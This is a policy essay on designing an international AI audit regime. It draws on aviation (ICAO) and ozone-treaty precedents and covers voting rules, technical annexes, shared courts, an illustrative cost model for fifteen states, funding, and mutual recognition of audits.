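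Even a narrow text needs definitions, and governments disagree more about definitions than about which subjects to cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but diverge in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen rely on a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. Negotiators could probably agree quickly on a list of subjects but then take months to define "model".

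Some prominent people in AI also want narrow agreements. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei's preference deserves some caution because broader rules would bind his company, but Bengio has no such company.

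### Who votes, and on what

States could require unanimity for the basic duties, which change rarely, and a two-thirds majority for technical details. Requiring unanimity for the details would be a mistake because even widely supported texts would often fail. If each of seventeen states is 95% likely to accept a text, and they decide independently, it has only a 42% chance of passing.

If only a few members have large AI companies, the others could outvote them every time under a simple two-thirds rule. The 1987 ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, faced a similar imbalance between large and small users of ozone-destroying chemicals. According to texts published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the treaty originally required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the total consumption of those chemicals. An amendment replaced this with separate majorities of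 the developing countries and of the other parties.

Suppose that three of fifteen states host AI developers and all fifteen vote. A two-thirds majority is ten votes. If the rule also requires a majority of the hosts and a majority of the other states, at least two of the three hosts and seven of the other twelve must agree. Any ten votes already include at least seven from the larger group, so in this example the extra condition protects only the hosts. They might refuse to join without it, but with it, two governments could block a stricter test for their own companies.

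### Changing technical rules without a new ratification

A threshold or test method belongs in a technical annex, because it will go out of date before the duty it supports. For example, a 2023 proposal for licensing AI models suggested a training threshold of 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the figure above which the EU now presumes systemic risk. If either number were in the body of a treaty, governments might have to ratify every change to it.

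The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, puts its standards in annexes. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of all member states object. A state that can't or won't follow it must notify ICAO of the difference, within sixty days of adoption if the standard is an amendment. Other states are required to accept that state's pilot licences and aircraft certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet the international minimum.

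In an AI version, the annex might add a test of whether a model can attack computer networks. If Togo had nobody to run the test, it could file a notice of the difference and remain a member. Ghana would then know that Togolese certificates didn't cover such attacks, and could refuse the certificates.

This works only if states file promptly and others can read what they filed. In 2013 ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* called the situation "far from satisfactory". In some instances differences took an average of 22 months to appear in print after an amendment applied, with a range of 8 to 45 months. Standards were changing too often for many states to keep up, and 52% of the states audited had no formal training programme for the staff involved. ICAO has since moved the system online, but similar delays would be a problem for AI rules because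 a model can go from leading to obsolete in less than 22 months.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a stricter method, called an adjustment, for changing the limits on chemicals it already lists. The parties try to reach consensus and can vote if they fail. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

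The parties first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. Through adjustments in 1990 and 1992, they moved to a complete phase-out in richer countries by January 1996, apart from essential uses. They adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

Adjustments cannot add a new chemical to the lists. When the parties decided in 2016 to control HFCs, a group of chemicals that warm the climate, they needed an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The United States ratified it in 2022.

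| | Aviation standards | Ozone adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An elected council, by two thirds | All parties, by consensus or a special majority |
| Can a state depart from the change? | Yes, by notifying a difference | No |
| Main weakness | Late or missing notices | Cannot add new substances |

For an AI audit regime, the ozone method suits thresholds and reporting deadlines, because one state's lower standard would expose all the others. It is harder to apply to detailed test methods, since the ozone parties voted mostly on percentages and dates, and ministers can't sensibly vote on how to question a language model. They could leave the methods to a technical committee and allow national differences, as in aviation. The treaty's list of dangers should be fairly general, or states will have to ratify an addition for every new kind of danger.

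### Central regulators, national regulators and audits of the regulator

A central regulator can employ specialists who would not have enough work in a small state. But it depends on national officials to seize money or documents, and its mistakes harm every member state. National regulators can seize these themselves, but may have no one who understands the evidence. The EU uses both kinds of regulator, but its central team is small and several national ones were set up late.

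If national regulators remain, someone needs to check that they do their job. ICAO began auditing national aviation regulators in January 1999 because of widespread concern about weak oversight, according to its *USOAP Background and Evolution*. Its auditors leave airline inspections to the regulator. They look at eight elements, including whether the regulator has qualified staff, monitors the airlines it has licensed and gets problems fixed.

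The audit measures "effective implementation", which is roughly the percentage of ICAO's questions that the state answers satisfactorily. The state then writes a plan to correct its failings, and ICAO can send a team to check the result. If the auditors find an especially serious gap, they record a "significant safety concern", which other governments can act on.

Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023, and an ICAO team returned in April 2026 to check its corrections, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). South Africa raised its score from 91.23% in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, according to the lawyers Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher.

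The world average was 67.71% at the end of 2024 (ICAO, 2025). States did worst at resolving safety issues (57.14%), monitoring companies after licensing them (63.07%) and having qualified technical staff (63.21%). So after twenty-five years of audits, in an industry where failures are highly visible, many states still struggle with the parts of supervision that come after passing a law. Nine significant safety concerns remained open in six states, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an OHADA member.

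ICAO's audits are infrequent and depend on governments' goodwill. Tanzania was due to have a two-week full audit in April 2026, its first since 2017, according to African Pilot (2025). States asked to postpone about 30% of the separate aviation security audits between 2022 and 2024. ICAO also relies increasingly on voluntary funding and on experts whom governments lend.

An AI version of these audits would help Cameroon in its dispute with Senegal. The auditors could ask whether Senegal's authority had anyone who could follow an auditor's report, and whether it had ever withdrawn an accreditation. But nine years between visits would be far too long.

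States in one region can also share a regulator and let outsiders check it. The East African Community has an aviation safety agency in Entebbe, and ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists a new programme for assessing such regional bodies.

### Certifying states: the 2023 proposal

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI, with a trade sanction. An International AI Organization would certify states that had laws meeting a common minimum standard and could enforce them. Each state would license its own developers, large training runs and data centres. The organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, to spare small states the cost.

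Certified states would then ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states. If a company in Kenya sold hospital software that relied on a model from an uncertified state, no certified state would let the software in, even if Kenya had a certificate. Certified states could also refuse to export AI chips to the uncertified state.

In the strongest version, a state would have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Governments often fail to enforce treaties because each hopes that another will take on the dispute. Under this version, a government that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to change its law and risk losing its certification.

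Aviation shows that such pressure is feasible. The United States assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can keep out the airlines of those that don't, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. But a customs officer can see an aeroplane, whereas it is much harder to discover which model a programmer used to write part of a hospital's software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control.

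The sanction also depends on large markets taking part. If fifteen small states banned products that used American models, they would probably suffer more than the developers. Trager and colleagues themselves warn that if one key state left, a cascade of others could follow. They wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but more than three years later the organisation does not exist.

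### Proposals since 2025

Belfield (2025) proposed a plan modelled on nuclear safety in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It combines national regulation, an international agency, an agreement on advanced chips and an American-led partnership to develop AI. The agency would grow in phases, beginning with tests of leading models and a network of national AI safety institutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this and similar plans rely on tools that aren't ready, such as chips that reliably measure their own use.

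*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. They also wanted shared incident reporting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States and China were not among the 21 countries, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

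President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that his government would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). China has preferred its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported 29 signatories in July. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the treaty (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). WAICO's stated aims are cooperation and helping poorer countries build capacity, and it has announced no power to audit anyone.

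On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A year is very short for a treaty but might be enough for common definitions. Two weeks earlier, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement, had described the risks of leading models as global. Neither initiative has yet imposed a binding duty on developers.

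### The court and its technical judges

Which court hears a developer's challenge should depend on who made the decision. If a central regulator refuses a certificate, the developer can sue the regulator directly in the shared court, as companies fined by the European Commission do. If national regulators decide, states can choose between final appeals to the shared court and preliminary references from national courts.

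In OHADA, an African regime of uniform business law, national supreme courts resisted letting a regional court decide final appeals. Preliminary references, in which national courts ask the regional court to interpret the shared law and then decide the case themselves, cause less friction. In an AI regime, however, national judges would have to apply the regional court's answers to technical evidence they rarely see. If fifteen states had ten appeals a year between them, each state would average one about every eighteen months.

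Technical judges, like those of the Unified Patent Court, would help most in a shared court that decides cases itself. Ten appeals a year would not keep specialists in several fields busy, so they would have to work part-time, perhaps alongside a university post. The court could instead appoint an independent expert for each case. Both sides could question the expert in public, which they can't do with a judge. Appointing experts seems better for a small regime, provided the court pays enough to compete with AI companies.

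The treaty should also require notice and an expert opinion before governments change the court's powers, because southern African leaders disabled the SADC Tribunal by not replacing its judges.

### Fifteen states, forty audits and ten appeals

An invented example gives a rough idea of what pooling could save. Suppose that developers want to sell forty AI systems a year in fifteen states, and that every system needs an audit. All the figures below are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

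- An audit takes four auditors ten weeks each. An auditor has forty weeks a year for this work, so forty audits need forty auditors.
- A national authority needs at least eight auditors to cover all the necessary skills, however few audits it does.
- One audit in four leads to an appeal, which takes three judges eight weeks each. At forty working weeks a year, ten appeals need six judges.
- An auditor costs €150,000 a year and a judge €200,000, including support.
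- A central office costs another €3 million a year for managers, translators and secure computers. A smaller national office costs €400,000.

The pooled body therefore costs

40 × €150,000 + 6 × €200,000 + €3 million = €10.2 million

Fifteen separate bodies cost more, but how much more depends on whether they accept each other's audits.

| | One pooled body | Fifteen bodies, one audit per system | Fifteen bodies, six audits per system | Fifteen bodies, fifteen audits per system |
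|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits a year | 40 | 40 | 240 | 600 |
| Auditors | 40 | 120 | 240 | 600 |
| Appeals a year | 10 | 10 | 60 | 150 |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 6 | 6 | 36 | 90 |
| Annual cost | €10.2 million | €25.2 million | €49.2 million | €114 million |

The difference in cost comes mainly from repeated audits. If every state insists on its own audit, the separate bodies cost about eleven times as much as the pooled one. Doubling the cost of auditors raises both budgets but increases that ratio only to about thirteen. Doubling the cost of judges adds only €1.2 million to the pooled budget. The supply of qualified judges matters more than their cost, because fifteen countries would need at least forty-five who understood AI evidence, for work that six could do.

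When states accept each other's audits, the main cost comes from the minimum team size. Each of the fifteen authorities would employ eight auditors but do fewer than three audits a year. If only five states keep teams of eight and the other ten rely on them, forty auditors are enough again, and the total falls to €13.2 million, even with a small office in all fifteen states. That is only €3 million more than the pooled body, so most of the saving comes from accepting audits and sharing teams, which states could do without creating a central regulator.

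### Paying for it

If the fifteen states split the pooled budget equally, each would owe €680,000 a year. OHADA and the East African Community have both struggled with arrears, and if three states paid nothing, the body would lose about €2 million, enough to pay for thirteen auditors. If developers' fees covered the whole budget, each audit would cost €255,000. A large developer could afford that, but it might keep a local start-up out of the market. An endowment that safely yielded 4% a year would have to start with €255 million.

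A mixture of fees and an endowment looks more robust. Developers could pay €150,000 per audit to cover the auditors, and an endowment of €105 million could pay for the judges and the office. The court would then keep its income even if developers submitted fewer systems. Developers should pay the fee to the common body, which would choose the auditor, so that auditors couldn't win business by being lenient.

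### Joining, opting out and leaving

Easy entry gives a regime more members but also more weak regulators and unpaid bills, while strict entry keeps out the states that most need help. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pakistan supported slowing the development of the most advanced AI but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention on AI, which would presumably be open to every member.

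States could join in two steps. A new member would accept the common duties and other members' certificates at once, but could accredit auditors only after its regulator passed an audit. Patients in a poorer country would get some protection immediately, and the other members would not have to trust a new regulator. The new member's government might resent its unequal status, so the regime should offer training and set a date for the audit.

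Opt-outs also attract members, but their drawbacks depend on what they cover. If states can opt out of the shared court, as in the Caribbean, the same text can come to mean different things in different states. An exclusion for military systems, like the EU's, does not have this effect.

A member that leaves should give notice, as in OHADA. The treaty also needs to settle what happens to certificates issued by the departing member's auditors. These could stay valid until their expiry dates if another member takes over supervision, because users such as hospitals need time to replace their software.

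States might also want to end or relax the rules together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that people proposing restrictions on AI development have paid little attention to how the restrictions would end. It considers capping the computing power used for training and raising the cap once certain conditions were met. States could likewise drop a test from an audit regime once evidence showed it was no longer useful, but the annex should specify who judges that evidence.

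### Working languages

English would probably be the cheapest working language for an AI regime, but it would put officials and judges who work in another language at a disadvantage. ICAO found in 2013 that states sometimes understood a standard differently after translating it, and its secretariat couldn't translate all the notices that governments filed about where their own rules differed from ICAO standards.

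Suppose the forty audits each produce a 200-page report, and translators charge €40 a page. Translating every report into two more languages would cost €640,000 a year, about 6% of the pooled body's budget. Translating only a ten-page summary of each audit and ten thirty-page judgments would cost €56,000. The regime could therefore keep technical files in English and publish its duties, summaries and judgments in every working language. A party that needs a full report for an appeal should get a free translation, so that the cost doesn't shift to those who don't read English.

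### Mutual recognition or a model law as the cheaper route

The fifteen-state example is also an argument against building more common institutions than necessary. If all fifteen states accepted audits by five competent authorities, the cost would be nearly as low as with a central body. The states would not have to give a common institution power over their companies, and they could begin with two or three members that already trust each other.

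States could also build on existing arrangements. In many industries, national accreditation bodies check that testing firms are competent, and accept one another's work through the international networks IAF and ILAC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, counts membership of these networks as one measure of a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation. Trade agreements are another option. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which it says requires members to base domestic regulations on international standards.

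A model law requires even less of states and could help align definitions that now differ between countries. Southern Africa's model data-protection law suggests that some parliaments would take years to act and then write their own version. A model law also doesn't oblige anyone to accept a foreign audit, so it works better alongside mutual recognition than in place of it.

Mutual recognition is most vulnerable to a state that certifies laxly. Suppose that eight of the forty systems are unsafe and five states audit them. Auditors in four of the states catch 90% of unsafe systems, but those in the fifth catch only 40%. If the unsafe systems are spread evenly, each state gets 1.6 of them, and the expected number that pass is

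4 × 1.6 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.6 = 1.6

If the developers of all eight choose the lax state, the number rises to

8 × 0.6 = 4.8

All fifteen states must then admit three times as many unsafe systems, although no auditor has become worse. The lax state may even gain, because it earns a fee on every audit while its neighbours bear most of the harm.

Members could let a state refuse another member's certificate when it has evidence of danger, but a government might use that power to protect a local company. They could audit one another's regulators, as in aviation, though a bad regulator might operate for years between visits. The cheapest remedy is probably to have a small common office assign each system to one of the five states at random, instead of letting developers choose the state. The expected number of unsafe systems that passed would then fall back to 1.6. The office would need only a few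 staff, but the states would have to let it send their own companies to a foreign auditor.
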